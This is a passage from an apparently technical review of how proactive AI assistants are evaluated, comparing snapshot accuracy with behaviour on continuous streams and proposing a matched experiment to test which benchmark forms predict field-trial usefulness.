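- *Time saved* is the time between a correct "yes" and the end of the step, as a share of the most the assistant could have saved.
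- *Wrong moves* are steps where the first "yes" came while the step was not correctly completed, as a share of all steps.

| Model and input | Correct single answers | Time saved | Wrong moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | 82.6% | 45.3% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, image, dialogue and reading times | 81.6% | 44.9% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.4, image and dialogue | 78.0% | 32.3% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5.1, image, dialogue and reading times | 75.6% | 29.7% | 44.3% |

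In this comparison, the setup with the most accurate single answers also made the most wrong moves. Andrist and colleagues conclude that accuracy does not reliably identify the best system for the user. Their main results support this more strongly for avoiding wrong moves than for saving time. Across the seven setups that queried the model every second, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.82 with time saved but almost zero (−0.04) with avoiding wrong moves.

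The difference arises because a single early "yes" is enough to cause a wrong move. Suppose a model wrongly answers "yes" with probability *f* each time, and the assistant checks *n* times before the user finishes. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

With *f* = 2% and *n* = 20, the model is right 98% of the time while the user is working, but the assistant moves on too early in 33% of steps. In practice, successive images look alike and errors tend to cluster, so the chance of moving on too early is usually lower than the formula implies.

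Repeated checks can also help an assistant catch a need. In the clinic example, if a model has a 50% chance of recognising the need at each check, independently of the others, three checks before the partner's text would give it an 87.5% chance of catching the need. The same snapshot score can therefore lead to different results on a stream, depending on how often the assistant checks.

Andrist and colleagues also let the models decide when to check again. Gemini 3.1 Pro then made wrong moves in 11.0% of the steps and saved 31.9% of the available time. An assistant that simply waited ten seconds longer than an expert had needed for each step would have made wrong moves in 18.7% of the steps, fewer than every model setup in the main results except this Gemini one, although it would have saved less time.

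### Recorded users and live users

The people in these recordings never received the early instructions, so the time saved is hypothetical. Some might have ignored a correct instruction, and others might have recognised a premature one as wrong and carried on. Only a live trial would show how people respond, but Andrist and colleagues argue that it is too soon for one. With so many errors, users' frustration could make it impossible to tell whether they valued well-timed help. In their view, testers should use recordings to find promising designs, then try these with people once error rates are lower.

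*Jarvis*, the meeting assistant described earlier, was tested in both synthetic discussions and live meetings. Its prompt timing seems to have carried over fairly well to the live meetings, although the two tests used slightly different time limits. Jarvis also had to recognise facts that contradict a document, which is easier than recognising most everyday needs.

A trial has to include several assistants with different offline scores to show whether those scores predict usefulness. A trial of one assistant can test whether a particular score carries over, but not whether a ranking does. Asking participants whether they found that assistant useful does not solve this, because they might like it for the same reasons it scored well offline, for its convenient display, or because they were comparing it with no assistant at all.

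### What a failed snapshot can show

Snapshots still have some value despite predicting live behaviour poorly, because a failed snapshot may be more informative than a successful one. If a model is given the school's voicemail and the relevant evidence and still doesn't alert anyone, it is unlikely to do better when it has to find the message among hundreds of others.

The results are broadly consistent with this argument. In Omni-Life, all 12 systems and the human participants had lower intervention recall on the stream than accuracy on the content questions. In *StreamVibe*, recall was lower in the replay in 19 of 21 comparisons (seven models on three kinds of request). Both exceptions were JoyAI, which also responded at most of the nearby quiet moments in the replay.

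A snapshot score is still not a strict upper limit on recall on a stream, because the assistant may have several chances to notice a need, and later events can make it clearer. A model that overlooks one unexplained call from the school may respond correctly after a second. A model can also fail a snapshot for reasons that don't matter on a stream, such as answering in the wrong format. The argument for treating the score as a limit is strongest when the snapshot contains all the evidence the assistant will ever get, and the model fails it repeatedly and in the same output format.

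A replay also differs from live use because the recorded people cannot react to the alerts. Interactive simulations add reactions, but a good score on one measure still need not imply a good score on another. In Proactivity-Gym, task capability had a correlation of only 0.31 with choosing the right task at the right time in individual runs. Snapshots taken only at moments when help is due also miss premature interventions, which accounted for about half of the responses that annotators rejected in HALO.

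### A matched experiment

A better test of prediction would use the same opportunities in all four test forms and compare the resulting rankings with those from a trial in daily life.

1. **Prepare the streams.** Volunteers record whole days, including days when they need no help. Annotators mark the actionable windows before any model runs. The researchers add rare events, such as the school's voicemail, to copies of some streams.
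2. **Choose the checkpoints.** The researchers pick one moment inside each window and a random sample of quiet moments, and record how they sampled them. The snapshot and prefix checkpoint tests use exactly the same moments.
3. **Run the full streams.** The fixed replay plays every event in order. The interactive simulation starts with the same events, and a simulated user takes over after the assistant's first intervention.
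4. **Keep everything else equal.** Every test uses the same instructions, tools, model settings and graders. The assistant always writes an alert or stays silent, and never chooses from a list of answers.
5. **Run a field trial.** Volunteers use each assistant for several weeks, in random order. They rate its alerts, and every evening they report any needs it missed.

Snapshots and checkpoints need one extra control because the correct answer can depend on what the assistant has already done, as at 14:20 in the clinic example. The researchers should run each checkpoint twice, once with no earlier alert in the history and once with an appropriate one. A third run could use the history the assistant produced in the replay, as *StreamVibe* does. Comparing these runs would show how much of a difference in scores comes from the assistant's own earlier actions.

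For each test form, the researchers would calculate the share of needs met and the number of false alerts per day. Snapshots and checkpoints can only estimate false alerts, so the sampling of quiet moments matters. The researchers would then rank the assistants on each measure and calculate the rank correlation with the field trial. They should choose the measures in advance, since the choice between F1 and Youden's index alone can change a correlation from 0.04 to 0.93.

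The pattern of correlations would show what each form adds:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All four forms predict the field ranking about equally well | Judgement at single moments matters most, and the cheapest test is enough to rank assistants |
| Prefix checkpoints predict it better than snapshots | The order and content of earlier events matter |
| The fixed replay predicts it better than prefix checkpoints | The assistant's own memory, repeated alerts or behaviour in quiet periods matter |
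| The simulation predicts it better than the fixed replay | Users' reactions matter, and the simulated user reproduces them well enough |
| No form predicts it | The labels do not reflect what users want, or the field results are too noisy |

The experiment would need many more assistants than studies have used so far. With seven assistants, an observed rank correlation of 0.75 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.96. With 20, the range would be about 0.45 to 0.9. Researchers could increase the number by running the same model with different memories or thresholds for speaking, but these versions resemble one another, so they add less information than separate models.

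A field trial is also an imperfect standard. It cannot repeat the recorded opportunities, because each volunteer lives through different events. A few weeks may also contain no emergencies, so the trial's ranking would mainly reflect everyday alerts. The researchers could check the ranking's reliability by randomly splitting the volunteers into two groups and comparing the groups' rankings. If these disagree, a low correlation with a snapshot test could be due to the trial rather than the snapshots.
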